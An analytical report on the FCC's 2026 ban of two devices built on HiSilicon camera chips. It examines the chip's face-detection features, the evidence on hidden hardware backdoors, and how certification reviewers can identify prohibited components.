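In the FCC's *Erratum* (2026), dated 13 August, OET corrected numbering errors in the final rules and repeated that they would take effect 30 days after publication. The Federal Register published the rules separately, with an effective date of 13 October. A Pillsbury alert that gives this date probably came out before 26 August, because it lists 21 September as the deadline for reply comments, and the FCC moved that deadline to 28 September on 26 August. Companies therefore probably knew the start date by late August and had more notice than the 30 days in the order.

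## What is the HiSilicon chip, and what does it do with faces?

The two banned devices probably contained the Hi3516CV610, a chip that HiSilicon sells for security cameras. It is a system on a chip (SoC), which combines a processor, video circuits and most of the other electronics a camera needs. HiSilicon advertises built-in software that finds faces in a picture, but not software that identifies the people, though a device maker could add that.

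### How certain the model is

The chip's model number, Hi3516CV610, is an inference, and Tom's Hardware is the only outlet to name it. Citing The Verge, a technology news site, Tom's Hardware reports that both devices contain a "HiSilicon Smart Vision SoC", then describes the Hi3516CV610. Smalley and Lai both quote the FCC's statement and repeat HiSilicon's advertising, but neither gives a model.

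The inference is reasonable. HiSilicon's Chinese-language product brief, *Hi3516CV610 Ultra-HD Smart Vision SoC* (2024), has "Smart Vision" in its title. It presents the chip as a product for the security industry, usually called *anfang* in Chinese, and lists built-in face detection. These points match the two phrases the FCC quoted, though "security" sounds milder than "surveillance".

However, the same phrases would fit other HiSilicon chips. "Hi3516" is the name of a family, and HiSilicon's *Hi3516* (2011) described an early member as a chip for networked surveillance cameras. The family has had face detection for almost as long, since the feature appears in DatasheetQ's *Hi3516 Full-HD IP Camera SoC*, a copy of an early data sheet. The Hi3516CV610 comes in seven versions, and the two devices might not contain the same chip.

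HiSilicon's brief also doesn't mention dashboard cameras or video transmitters. It names only security cameras, such as dome cameras and cameras with two lenses. This omission is only weak evidence against the Hi3516CV610, because device makers often use camera chips for other purposes. For example, *HI3516CV610 Thermal Imaging IP Camera Main Board 1*, from the Chinese circuit board designer Allwinway, includes a catalogue with three designs for sending high-definition video over a network, all based on a related chip, the Hi3516A.

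### What is on the chip

HiSilicon gives these figures for the 20S version of the Hi3516CV610:

| Feature | Specification |
|---|---|
| Main processor | Two Arm Cortex-A7 cores at 950 megahertz |
| Neural processing unit (NPU) | 1 trillion operations per second |
| Largest picture | 3840 × 2160 pixels ("4K") at 20 frames per second |
| Largest picture at 30 frames per second | 3200 × 1800 pixels |
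| Built-in working memory | 128 megabytes |
| Network connections | Wired Ethernet, or Wi-Fi through a separate module |
| Typical power use | About 1 watt |

The NPU is the part of the chip that runs neural networks, the kind of software that finds objects in pictures. The 10B, which appears to be the cheapest version, has an NPU half as fast and a lower maximum resolution.

This chip is modest by current standards. The Raspberry Pi 2, a hobby computer from 2015, had four of the same processor cores at nearly the same speed. *SD3403V100 ultra-HD Smart IP Camera SoC* (2021) describes another HiSilicon camera chip, which has an NPU four times as fast as this one's and can process 4K video at 60 frames per second.

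Tom's Hardware writes that the Hi3516CV610 comes with Wi-Fi, but HiSilicon lists only a connection for a Wi-Fi module. A dashboard camera with this chip therefore needs a separate module, quite possibly from another company, to send anything to a phone. The FCC would have to check that module separately under its rule on modular transmitters.

### One frame's path through the chip

A frame starts in the image sensor, which sits behind the lens and is separate from the chip. At the chip's highest resolution, the sensor measures light at about 8.3 million points. At 12 bits per point, a frame is roughly 100 million bits. Each point measures only one colour, so the raw data don't yet make a normal picture.

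The chip's image-processing circuits fill in the missing colours, correct faulty pixels, brighten the dark corners that lenses produce, and reduce noise. In high-contrast scenes, they can merge two exposures so that a person standing in front of a bright shop window doesn't appear as a silhouette.

The finished picture then goes two ways. A reduced copy goes to the NPU, which runs it through a neural network trained to find faces. Camera chips have a special circuit for this so that the network can run in parallel with all the other processing, according to an explanation quoted in asmag, a trade magazine for the security industry. For each face, the network outputs a rectangle's coordinates and a confidence score, which is very little data compared with the picture.

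Meanwhile, the video encoder compresses the full-size picture, mainly by storing what has changed since earlier frames. Uncompressed 4K video from the sensor would take about 2 billion bits per second, while the encoder outputs at most 80 million. HiSilicon claims that a four-megapixel camera can store a day of video in 5 gigabytes, or less than half a million bits per second. This is presumably for a scene where little moves. The view from a moving car changes constantly, so a dashboard camera would need far more.

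Finally, the main processor writes the compressed video to a memory card or sends it to the network. The encoder can produce a second, smaller version at the same time, which is useful for a live preview on a phone. The device's software can save the rectangles around the faces, draw them on the picture, use them to trigger an alert or discard them. An ordinary recording contains no separate data about faces unless the software adds it.

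### How much the NPU can do in one frame

An operation is a single multiplication or addition. At 20 frames per second, one trillion operations per second leave at most 50 billion for each frame:

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 20 = 50,000,000,000

Real programs don't reach this maximum, partly because the NPU has to wait for data from memory. A program that reaches a third of it can perform about 17 billion operations per frame.

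Suppose a compact face detector needs 1 billion operations to search a 640 × 360 pixel picture. This would take the NPU about 3 milliseconds, out of the 50 milliseconds before the next frame arrives. A 4K picture has 36 times as many pixels, so searching it at full size would take around 36 billion operations, more than twice what the NPU can do in 50 milliseconds.

This is why a camera would normally search a reduced copy, even though the detector could easily miss distant faces in it. A face 60 pixels wide in the original is only 10 pixels wide in the copy. To find distant faces, a designer could instead have the NPU search the full-size picture in every third frame.

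By the same arithmetic, the NPU is fast enough for face recognition. If a compact recognition program needs another 1 billion operations for each face, recognizing ten faces would take 10 billion. Adding the detector's 1 billion brings the total to 11 billion, which the NPU can still complete within a single frame. A larger, more accurate program might not fit, but it wouldn't have to run on every frame. It could identify each face once, and simpler software could then track that face from frame to frame.

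### Detection, tracking and recognition

Face detection needs no information about any particular person, because the software has learned from many examples what faces look like in general. It can also process each frame without using earlier ones.

Face tracking links detected faces from one video frame to the next. The software compares the positions of the rectangles, and often their contents, and gives each face a temporary number. The face keeps that number as the person crosses the picture. If the person leaves and comes back a minute later, a simple tracker will probably assign a new number.

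For face recognition, a second neural network turns the face into a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. To match the face to a person, the software needs stored lists made from reference pictures. It compares the new list with these and reports a match if one is similar enough.

If each reference takes 512 bytes, references for 10,000 people fit into about 5 megabytes, a small part of the chip's memory. They could also be stored on a server that receives the camera's pictures. A device could also build its own collection and recognize a stranger who passed on Monday and again on Thursday, without having the person's name.

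HiSilicon's brief for the Hi3516CV610 lists face detection among the NPU's built-in functions, along with detection of people, vehicles, parcels and pets. It lists tracking under another circuit, which also handles motion detection and perimeter alarms, and doesn't mention faces there. It doesn't list recognition at all. This is probably not loose wording, because HiSilicon's brief for a different chip, *Hi3536AV100 Decoding AI Processor* (2021), names both face detection and face recognition.

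The chip can also do more than its built-in functions. HiSilicon advertises that the NPU supports more than a hundred common algorithms and that customers can install their own. Small developers can do so too. A post on EEWorld, a Chinese electronics site, offers a development board for the Hi3516CV610 with links to a software kit and video tutorials. A device maker could add face recognition without changing the chip, but would need a suitable program and a set of reference faces.

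If the chip is a Hi3516CV610, the reports that changed the FCC's "detection" to recognition therefore went beyond HiSilicon's description. Sputnik correctly referred to detection at first, in a summary of a Reuters report, but switched to recognition less than three hours later. Tom's Hardware put "face tracking" in its headline, although the article refers to detection. Tracking is closer to HiSilicon's description than recognition is, since the chip can at least track things.

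### What the two devices might do with it

Most uses of such software are ordinary. In examples from the chip designer Arm, a camera can alert its owner that a parcel has arrived, the dog has left the garden or the baby is awake, and it can count the cars in a car park or the visitors to a shop. In security cameras, the main benefit is fewer false alarms, because the camera can send an alert for a person but not for a cat. Many cameras also use face detection to set the exposure so that faces are neither too dark nor too bright.

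In a dashboard camera, face detection would be most useful if a second lens pointed at the driver. The software has to find the driver's face before it can check whether the eyes are closing or the driver is looking at a phone. Face detection is less useful in a camera that faces only the road. It could pick out people who approach the parked car, but detecting whole bodies would work better, since a person trying the door handle may not be facing the lens. A maker could also use face detection to blur passers-by before the driver shares a clip.

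A wireless video transmitter has a less obvious use for face detection. It sends a picture from a camera to a screen with as little delay as possible, and for this it mainly needs the encoder. Face detection could plausibly help with compression, because the Hi3516CV610 can treat up to eight areas of the picture as regions of interest, and a designer could have it keep more detail in faces than in the background. But the maker may have chosen the chip because it was inexpensive and had a good encoder, and left the NPU unused.

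Nobody has publicly shown that face detection was switched on in either device. The line the FCC quoted describes what HiSilicon offers its customers, and the makers of the two products decide which of the chip's functions their software uses. A user manual describing alerts for tired drivers, or a neural network for faces in the software, would be good evidence that the dashboard camera used face detection. The public can't check for either while the products remain unnamed.

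### Other companies' chips do the same or more

Face detection is a standard feature of camera chips, including those from suppliers not on the Covered List. The American company Qualcomm, for example, advertises its QCS610 for face detection, face recognition, object tracking and people counting. HiSilicon's brief lists fewer functions for identifying and following people.

Some Chinese competitors also go further in their marketing. Sophgo's *deep learning vision processor with data security and open ecological chain* promotes a chip, with half the NPU speed of the Hi3516CV610, for machines that recognise employees as they arrive at work and for doors that open to known faces. Sophgo's *Artificial intelligent vision processor CV1835* suggests using another chip to give warnings about a driver's behaviour, the most likely use of face detection in a dashboard camera.

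The component rule would not stop the makers of the banned products from switching to Qualcomm's chip and selling devices that recognise faces. The HiSilicon marketing that the FCC quotes helps explain why the agency was worried about these products, but it describes a feature the agency accepts in chips from other suppliers.

### HiSilicon's place in the market

HiSilicon dates from 2004, according to *HiSilicon Technology Co., Ltd*, its member profile on the website of the Connectivity Standards Alliance, a smart-home industry group. It became the leading supplier of the main chips in cameras, with more than 500 million shipped, according to *The Chinese Communist Trojan Horses in Our CCTV*, an article from CEPA, a Washington think tank.

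HiSilicon also had customers outside China. IPVM compared cameras from several brands and noted that the Swedish company Axis, which designs its own chips for some models, used HiSilicon's in a few cameras of its Companion line. Some Chinese cameras used other companies' chips instead. A Hikvision model in the same comparison had one from Ambarella, a Silicon Valley company.

HiSilicon then came under two pressures, the first on demand for its chips. According to BloombergQuint, Ambarella told analysts that camera makers outside China were increasingly reluctant to work with HiSilicon on products for the US market and on government projects. Its chief executive, Fermi Wang, said this had helped Ambarella win designs from major customers that had previously used HiSilicon.

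The second was supply. In 2020 the Commerce Department extended its export controls on Huawei to chips that foreign factories made for the company with American technology. HiSilicon relied on outside factories and therefore lost its main manufacturer, the Taiwanese company TSMC. Even customers who had no objection to its chips could no longer count on getting them.

Huawei's return to using its own chips became widely known in September 2023. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that, according to the analysis firm TechInsights, Huawei's new Mate 60 Pro phone contained an advanced processor made in China by SMIC. A phone processor is much harder to make than a chip for a cheap camera, so this suggested that HiSilicon could have camera chips made in China too. By September 2024, HiSilicon was on the third version of its brief for the Hi3516CV610.

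It is unclear how much of the market HiSilicon has won back. CEPA's figure of 500 million is a running total, so it is a poor measure of current sales. Even a small share would affect many products, because buyers rarely know whose chip is in a camera. The October bans show that HiSilicon's chips were still going into new devices intended for the United States, years after Ambarella reported that camera makers were turning away from them.

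## How dangerous is a chip from a distrusted supplier, and what is the evidence?

The security case against the two banned devices is a general argument about suppliers, which the FCC made in its July order. The research that the agency cites there includes no test of a HiSilicon chip. The argument has four steps:

- A chip works beneath the operating system, so whoever controls the chip can undermine all the software that runs on it.
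- A hidden function in a chip is hard to find, and an update cannot always remove it.
- A listed company might build in such a function, on its own initiative or under pressure from a government.
- A device with a listed company's chip is therefore about as risky as a device that the company built itself.

The FCC finds that such devices pose "essentially the same unacceptable risks", but its technical explanation is more cautious. The agency says a listed company "could potentially introduce" malicious logic, and that the damage would depend on what the component does, what it can access and how the maker has built it into the device. That caution matters because the rule covers nearly every digital chip, however minor its job.

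### What a chip can control

A program can check a password or encrypt a file only if the processor carries out its instructions correctly, and the program usually can't tell when the processor doesn't. Chris McGuire, the analyst who asked for a wider ban, told the FCC that each logic-bearing component runs its own firmware beneath the operating system, at "the most privileged layer".

A camera's main chip handles every picture before anything encrypts it, so encryption can't keep the pictures from the chip. HiSilicon also supplies some of the software. According to Huawei's *Statement on the Media Reports About the Suspected Security Issues* (2020), equipment makers receive the chip with an operating system kernel (the core of the system) and the drivers that operate the hardware.

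McGuire's description fits small parts less well. A digital temperature sensor may run no firmware and handle only temperatures. It could report false readings, but it could hardly copy the camera's pictures.

The FCC cites Willis (2023) for a real example of a chip that endangered the device around it. Willis's team, Google's security research group Project Zero, found 18 flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems, the chips that connected many Samsung, Vivo and Google phones to mobile networks. Four let an attacker who knew only the phone number take over the modem from anywhere on the internet, without the owner tapping anything. The other 14 required a malicious network operator or access to the phone itself. Google made a rare exception to its disclosure policy and withheld the details of the four worst flaws, because Willis thought skilled attackers could quickly build a working attack.

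The flaws were in Samsung's own product, so the chip's maker was at fault. But Willis describes them as vulnerabilities to fix and does not suggest that Samsung hid a function on purpose. A March 2023 update fixed all four on Google's Pixel phones. The case is good evidence that a bad chip can expose a whole product to attack, but it does little to justify sorting chips by supplier, because Samsung is not on the FCC's Covered List.

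### How well a hidden function can hide

The best evidence on concealment comes from a chip that researchers sabotaged themselves. In *A2* (2016), Yang, Hicks and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether a dishonest factory could corrupt an honest customer's design. They took the layout of an open-source processor and added a tiny circuit in the empty space between its parts. The circuit collects small amounts of electric charge, which normally leak away. An attacker's program can deliberately produce a rare sequence of events that builds up enough charge to switch the circuit on, which gives the program full privileges on the processor.

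The team had the chip made, and the attack worked. A varied set of ordinary test programs did not trigger it. The added circuit can be as small as a single logic gate, the basic building block of a digital chip, whereas earlier designs of this kind needed hundreds. The evidence that the circuit evades other defences is less firm, since Yang and colleagues write only that their experiments "suggest" it does. Matthew Hicks told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that there were no tools for detecting such an attack. Inspectors can find malicious hardware if it is large enough to see or if it changes the chip's power use, speed or temperature, and the team designed its circuit to avoid both.

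This supports the FCC's claim that hidden functions are hard to detect, but Yang and colleagues assumed an honest designer and a dishonest factory, while the FCC is concerned about HiSilicon, which is itself the designer. A dishonest designer would have an easier task, because it could write the hidden function into the plans and run the tests itself. The study also suggests that a factory could sabotage an American company's design, which the component rule would cover only if the factory belonged to a listed company.

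The FCC adds that antivirus programs and firewalls are generally not designed to detect malicious logic in a chip. But a firewall can record what leaves a device, so a careful owner who knew nothing about the chip could notice the traffic from a camera that secretly uploaded video. A function that shut the camera down on a chosen date would give no such warning.

On repair, the FCC cites an attack on firmware. *LoJax* (2018), by the security company ESET, describes how the hacking group Sednit, also known as Fancy Bear, altered the firmware that starts a PC. The malicious code remained even after the operating system was reinstalled or the hard disk replaced. Removing it required rewriting the firmware by hand or replacing the motherboard. ESET found that the group had targeted government organisations in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe, and had altered the firmware at least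 once.

Outsiders, not a chip supplier, planted LoJax. Their tool worked only on machines whose protection against firmware changes was faulty or badly configured, and the flaw it exploited affected only older chipsets. ESET recommended Secure Boot, a setting that makes a computer reject firmware without a valid signature. LoJax shows how hard it can be to remove malicious code from firmware, but it is an odd argument for a rule that doesn't cover firmware.

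The AcidRain attack fits the FCC's argument even less well. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers knocked tens of thousands of satellite modems off Viasat's KA-SAT network. About 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost their remote monitoring. The FCC presents the attack as an example of what "compromised logic embedded in hardware" can do, but *AcidRain*, the report it cites, describes only malicious software.

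Viasat's *KA-SAT network cyber attack overview* explains that the attackers entered through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a system for remote access. From there they reached the part of the network that manages customers' modems and sent destructive commands to many modems at once. Viasat examined the modems and found no compromised electronic components and "no evidence of any supply-chain interference". A factory reset could restore them, but Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to get customers back online faster.

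Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen initially doubted parts of this account. They suggested a "supply-chain attack", meaning that the attackers had used Viasat's trusted management system to push their program onto the modems. Viasat then told journalists that the pair's analysis was consistent with its own. Aerospace America reports that a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University and an independent researcher who examined an attacked modem also concluded that the attackers got in through the VPN appliance. A chip's maker played no part in any of these accounts.

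### Whether the supplier would do it

None of the four cases involves a company that sabotaged a chip it sold. The FCC needs some reason to think that a listed company would do this, but it offers the least evidence on this point. It defers to Team Telecom's 2023 warning about "high-risk providers" and relies on the companies' existing entries on the Covered List. In its technical reasoning, it cites no instance of Chinese authorities ordering Huawei or HiSilicon to alter a chip.

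The worry is widespread. In November 2022 the British government told its departments to stop installing cameras at sensitive buildings if the makers were subject to Chinese security laws, according to the trade magazine Security Management. One such law, the National Intelligence Law of 2017, requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. The law firm Freshfields describes the concern about Hikvision and Dahua as the Chinese government's "potential ability" to use networked surveillance equipment for espionage. The government could have that ability without ever having tried to use it.

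The companies deny any danger. Hikvision told Security Management that its products were no threat to the United States and that the FCC's 2022 order had no technical or legal justification. Huawei pledged in its *Technical Analysis Report on the Suspected Security Issue* (2020) that neither it nor HiSilicon had ever placed backdoors (hidden ways into a device) or ever would, and that they would never allow anyone else to. The pledge is little evidence either way, because a company under secret orders would make it too.

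The component rule allows chips from HiSilicon's unlisted Chinese competitors, although Chinese law binds those companies too. If state pressure is the main danger, the Hudson Institute's broader proposal, which would also cover them, is a more natural response than the component rule. If the danger is particular to Huawei, the FCC could strengthen its case by describing that danger in the order.

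### A chip compared with a whole device

Suppose Huawei wanted to spy through cameras in the United States. If it built the entire camera, it would also write the application software and run the update server, so it could add a spying function years after the sale. If it supplied only the chip, another company would control the updates. HiSilicon would have to hide the function in advance, or slip it into a later driver update and hope the camera's maker installed it.

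The chip would also need a way to send out what it collected. A dashboard camera that connects only to the driver's phone can reach the internet only through that phone. A wireless video transmitter may only be able to send its picture to a screen in the same room. A home security camera that is always online has neither limit.

A chip could be worse in another respect, since one model can end up in products from many brands, including brands that people buy because they distrust Huawei. A hidden function in that chip could reach more homes and offices than Huawei's own cameras, which the FCC stopped approving in 2022.

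"Essentially the same" therefore reasonably describes the worst a camera's main processor could do. It is much less convincing for minor chips, and the FCC has not shown that the worst case is as likely when the listed company supplies only a part as when it makes the whole device.

### Flaws in products with HiSilicon chips

Two sets of findings from 2020 are more relevant to the banned products because they concern video equipment built on HiSilicon chips. In both cases, the evidence suggests that the flaws were in other companies' software, although headlines or early reports connected the flaws with HiSilicon.

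In February 2020 a researcher disclosed a backdoor in video recorders. It let outsiders switch on a remote login that was supposed to be off, then take over the recorder. The researcher at first attributed the backdoor to HiSilicon, but the code was in firmware that many brands had licensed from another Chinese company, Hangzhou Xiongmai Technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Security Cameras Doing More Surveillance Than Expected due to Firmware Backdoor*. The researcher corrected the report within days, and Xiongmai acknowledged the flaw later that month.

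Huawei acknowledged that the sample code HiSilicon gave its customers included a remote login of the same general type, as a tool for engineers developing a product. Huawei described this as common practice among chip suppliers. It said the login was off by default and had no preset password, and that HiSilicon strongly advised customers to delete it before mass production. HiSilicon therefore supplied a risky tool with a warning, but it did not supply the backdoor.

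The recorders had the kind of hidden access that the FCC fears, but a rule about chips would have addressed it only by coincidence, because Xiongmai's firmware would have been as dangerous on an American chip. Xiongmai was also not one of the five companies on the first Covered List.

The September 2020 findings concerned video encoders, which compress video and send it over a network, much as a wireless video transmitter does. The researcher Alexei Kojenov found several flaws, some of which let an attacker take over the device remotely. His report, *Backdoors and other vulnerabilities in HiSilicon based hardware video encoders* (2020), locates the flaws in "vendor application software", although its title mentions HiSilicon. He also warned that several vendors' products were affected and that no complete fixes existed.

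Vijay Sarvepalli of the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and companies handle newly found flaws, also attributed the problems to software bugs, including fixed passwords and poor checks on what users sent to the device. Sarvepalli noted that the encoders seemed to share software components and that their complex supply chain made it hard to tell which products were affected.

Huawei responded to each flaw two days after Kojenov's disclosure and attributed nearly all of them to the equipment makers' applications. One flaw allowed remote login with a fixed password, but Huawei said that HiSilicon's development kit did not turn on any network service or set a password. NIST's *CVE-2020-24218* (2020), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists that flaw under encoder firmware from Szuray. Such an entry identifies an affected product, but not necessarily the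 company that wrote the code. Since several brands shared the software, an unnamed supplier may have written it for all of them.

Kojenov's description and the recorder researcher's correction both support Huawei's denial. Neither case shows that the chips themselves are safe, because the researchers studied the software on the devices and did not examine the circuits.

### Judging the supplier instead of the product

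Critics of the October bans can point out that nobody has publicly reported finding a hidden function in either device. The rule is based on who supplied the chip, so the maker of a dashboard camera cannot win approval by proving that its HiSilicon chip is harmless. The same rule would allow a modem with the worst of the Exynos flaws.

The FCC replies that a clean record proves little because hidden logic can lie dormant, as in its example of the encryption chip. Buyers have "no ability to inspect or audit" the chips in a product and usually don't know who made them. The FCC therefore wants the device's maker to check its suppliers once, so that its customers don't bear the risk.

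A made-up calculation shows why a clean test may not reassure anyone. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a chip has a hidden function, and that a test would find such a function 20 percent of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the function is there falls only slightly:

(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.05 × 0.20) ≈ 0.04, or 4 percent

With a test that finds 90 percent of hidden functions, the chance would fall to about 0.5 percent. The *A2* study suggests that ordinary chip tests are closer to the weak kind.

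The same calculation applies to every chip. It explains why testing can't remove a suspicion, but it doesn't establish the initial 5 percent. The FCC needs a reason to start with a higher figure for HiSilicon than for Samsung or Qualcomm, and its reason is the government's judgement of Huawei. Officials may have classified evidence for that judgement, but outsiders can't assess it.

One can still defend the bans as a precaution. If another supplier's chip does the same job for a similar price, even a small chance of sabotage may be reason enough to avoid HiSilicon's. This defence needs much less proof than the claim that the two devices were dangerous, but it depends heavily on what the replacement costs.

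### What evidence would help decide

Naming the two devices would be the obvious first step. Independent researchers could then buy samples sold abroad, record their network traffic for several months and look for data that no documented feature explains. They could also extract the firmware and compare it with the code that HiSilicon gives its customers. If they found a hidden function, the comparison would help show whether HiSilicon or the device's maker had added it, the question that caused confusion in 2020.

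The circuits would be much harder to check. According to Yang and colleagues, the best-hidden kind of sabotage alters existing transistors without adding any, and finding it requires stripping a chip layer by layer and photographing it with an electron microscope. The images are most useful when compared with the original design, which HiSilicon would have to provide. A mismatch would suggest tampering at the factory. If HiSilicon had put the function into the design, the images would match it, and reviewers would have to work out what each suspicious circuit was for.

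Evidence about the supplier could come from court records, declassified intelligence or a former employee's documents. A single authenticated order to alter a chip would strengthen the FCC's case more than another laboratory demonstration. Years of clean inspections by reviewers with full access to HiSilicon's designs and code would make sabotage less likely, but would not rule it out in the next batch of chips.

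Researchers could also test the FCC's comparison between a chip and a whole device. They could modify the lowest-level code on a camera's main chip, leave the rest of the camera under another company's control, and measure how much video they could extract unnoticed. They could then repeat the experiment with a minor chip, such as the one that runs the status display. If they could extract nearly all the video through the main chip and none through the minor one, the results would support the October bans but not the full breadth of the rule.

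## How can the FCC find out which chips are inside a device?

The FCC has no routine way to learn who made each chip in a device. An applicant for certification signs a statement that the device qualifies for approval and files photographs and technical documents, but does not have to file a list of parts. A reviewer may or may not notice a listed company's part in those files. In its July order, the FCC acknowledged that the certification record "was not designed to capture" where a device's components come from.

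### What an applicant files, and who checks it

Before October, a company applying to certify a new dashboard camera could attest that the camera was eligible for approval without knowing who made its processor. Now that statement can be false if a listed company made the processor, so the applicant has to find out. Lai reports that applicants must confirm that their products contain no prohibited parts. They don't have to say which parts they checked or who made them.

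The application also includes photographs of the camera's circuit boards, a diagram of how its main parts connect and a description of how it works. The FCC asks for these documents mainly to understand how a device produces radio energy, but they often also reveal the main chip, which is usually one of the largest parts on the board.

According to the FCC, the certification body then uses the applicant's documents and test data to decide whether the device meets the technical rules and whether it is covered equipment. The applicant chooses the certification body and pays for the review, so a body that asks awkward questions about chips may lose business to a competitor.

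The July order directed OET to tell certification bodies about the component rule and to set up a procedure for applications already pending. It did not prescribe a review method, so it is unclear whether reviewers must identify every chip in the photographs or may trust the signed statement unless something looks wrong. The certification bodies' council has issued more detailed instructions before, in its February 2025 guidance on listed software.

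A certification body can ask the FCC's Office of Engineering and Technology (OET) about a doubtful application before deciding on it. Either of them can set aside an approval within 30 days of the grant, but after that the FCC has to go through a revocation procedure. The FCC can also require the holder of an approval to send in a sample, which FCC engineers can open.

### How the two HiSilicon chips may have come to light

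The FCC has not explained how it learned of the chips in the two banned products. The simplest possibility is that the makers named them in their paperwork. The component rule was only nine days old, and a company that had used HiSilicon chips for years might not have known about it. A reviewer could also have seen the HiSilicon name in a photograph, or a competitor could have tipped off the FCC about a model already on sale abroad.

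Smalley reports that the FCC's press release quoted HiSilicon's advertising for the chips, so someone had probably identified a model or product line, not just the manufacturer. A legible marking or a circuit diagram would have been enough for that.

If the makers disclosed the chips, the bans are evidence that the rule works on honest applicants, but not that the FCC can catch a company that hides a chip.

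### How a listed company's chip can go unnoticed

A chip normally carries its maker's logo and a part number. A reviewer can read both in a sharp photograph and look up the part. But a heat sink or a blob of resin can cover the marking, and some manufacturers sand it off to make their products harder to copy. Others print their own part number on a chip they bought. This is worse than a missing marking because the reviewer has no reason to ask questions.

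Many devices never reach a reviewer. A camera maker that installs an already certified Wi-Fi module can often authorize the rest of the camera through the SDoC route, which involves no filing. The module's file has photographs of the module but not of the camera's main board. A HiSilicon processor on that board would still be illegal, because the component rule applies to both routes, but no FCC document would show it. The FCC describes a similar loophole for routers, whose makers may avoid the authorization process by relying on a module's FCC ID. Lerman Senter notes that the agency keeps no database of SDoC devices, so it can't search them for suspicious products.

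Rebranding makes it harder to act on a discovery. The FCC's rules let one company sell another's approved device under its own name if the circuits are the same, and the other company can even get a separate FCC ID without new tests. The FCC says companies have abused this procedure, and gives the example of Eken, a foreign maker of video doorbells. In February 2024, security researchers disclosed flaws that let hackers watch the video from Eken's doorbells, and an FCC commissioner began asking retailers about them. Twelve days later, a company called Converge Beauty obtained new FCC IDs for "electrically identical" doorbells with a filing that Eken employees had signed.

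A company can also apply for its own certification of a rebranded device, and the FCC then receives no statement connecting that device to the original. If officials found a prohibited chip in one doorbell, they would have no quick way to find the same doorbell sold under other names.

A reviewer who can read every marking still needs to know which company names to look for, and there is no central list. The FCC should already have many of the names, because its rules require listed companies to report the names and contact details of their subsidiaries and affiliates, and to update them within 30 days of a change. But this record relies on companies that the government considers security risks to report honestly, and manufacturers can't check their suppliers against it unless the FCC publishes it in a usable form.

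### Tracing one module through two suppliers

Imagine a twelve-person company in Oregon that makes wildlife cameras. It buys a ready-made camera module from a supplier in Taiwan and adds a battery, a radio and a waterproof case. Before applying for certification, it asks the supplier who made the module's digital parts.

The supplier names the makers of the image sensor, the memory chip and the power controller. The Oregon company looks up who owns each maker and finds no connection to a listed company. The fourth item is a small video-processing board that the supplier buys from a second company, in Shenzhen.

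The Shenzhen company won't identify the processor on its board because it considers that a trade secret. Instead, it offers a signed letter stating that the board contains nothing from any company on the Covered List. The company could sincerely believe this and be wrong. The processor might come from HiSilicon, which Huawei owns, and an employee who searched the list for "HiSilicon" would have found nothing because the list names Huawei but not HiSilicon. The Oregon company should therefore ask who designed the chip and who owns the designer.

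If the FCC gets no answer, it can remove the module's cover and read the chip's marking. If the marking is missing, an engineer can connect a cable to the board and read the messages that many processors send as they start up, which often include the chip's name. A specialist laboratory could open the chip itself, but buying another module may be cheaper.

A single check is also not enough, because the Shenzhen company might switch to a HiSilicon processor a year later if it is cheaper or easier to get. The Oregon company would then be selling a prohibited version of an approved camera, perhaps without knowing it. The Oregon company can reduce this risk by contractually requiring both suppliers to announce any change of chip and by opening a module from each new batch.

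Hikvision, citing several industry commenters, told the FCC that tracing parts in this way would be unworkable. The FCC disagreed, saying that manufacturers need to look only for digital parts from listed companies and that bills of materials are already common in supply-chain management. This is reasonable for a large manufacturer, whose suppliers have strong reason to answer its questions, but a company that buys a few thousand modules a year has much less influence over its suppliers.

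### What can happen to an applicant who gives a false answer

The most direct penalty is losing the approval through the shortened revocation procedure. The FCC can also propose a fine, and knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency can be a crime.

The Eken case shows how large the fines can be and also their limits. In November 2024, after Eken failed to respond to its first inquiries, the FCC proposed the maximum legal fine of $730,000. It accused Eken of giving false information about its US agent for legal papers, an offence unrelated to the doorbells' flaws or chips. The FCC says applicants have invented agents' names and addresses multiple times, which puts those applicants beyond the reach of American law.

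The fines for ignoring the FCC's questions have been smaller. In July 2026 the agency proposed fines totaling about $200,000, an average of $25,000 each, for eight companies that had allegedly not answered its letters about whether they had sought to market restricted devices in the United States, according to Law360's *FCC Floats $200K In Fines Over 'Covered List' Probes*. A company might prefer to risk the fine if a truthful answer would end its American sales. The companies could also contest the proposed fines.

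No account of the October bans mentions a fine or accuses either applicant of a false statement.

### What the FCC proposed in July 2026

The FCC published many further proposals with the component rule. Several would help it find out what is inside a device, who is behind it and whom to hold responsible.

#### A list of parts

The FCC's most important proposal for identifying chips is to require every application for certification to include signed hardware and software bills of materials, which it compares to the ingredient labels on food. These would list who produced each component, where it was made, and each country's percentage of the total component value. Approval holders would have 30 days to report any change.

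The FCC also asked about limiting the requirement to logic-bearing parts, to product categories such as drones and routers, or to higher-risk equipment, such as equipment from countries the government considers foreign adversaries. Lai describes a requirement to give the country of origin of each logic-bearing part, but that is one of these narrower options, and the main proposal also covers parts such as screws.

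A dishonest applicant could lie in a parts list too, but a specific lie is easier to disprove. If a company certifies that its processor came from Qualcomm, an engineer can open a sample and check. The FCC makes a similar point about Odyssey Robot, which it accuses of falsely claiming that its drones were made in the United States. Odyssey had named an American assembler, although the rules did not require it to. The assembler said it had not built the drones, and the FCC says OET would not otherwise have learned of the alleged lie.

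#### Who is behind the product

To uncover rebranding, the FCC asked whether applicants should provide a signed list of every company that produced the device. They might also have to disclose the brand and model names it is sold under, and any electrically identical products they know of.

Such a list requires a clear definition of a producer. The FCC suggested writing its existing broad interpretation, which includes designers, into the rules. Two makers of radio modules want to change this in opposite directions:

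- Eagle Electronics, an American company, wants an exception for products that began as a foreign design but are now under exclusive American control. An American company would have to control the design and all software updates, block updates from anyone else and obtain an independent security evaluation. Eagle argues that without the exception, American companies could not bring foreign technology home and make it safer.
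- Telit Cinterion wants the definition to include any company that supplies a device, signs its firmware, runs its update servers or holds its encryption keys.

Telit Cinterion's version better reflects how someone could take over a device after it's sold, since whoever controls the updates can change what the device does. It would also make the list of producers much longer and harder to check.

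#### Devices that file nothing

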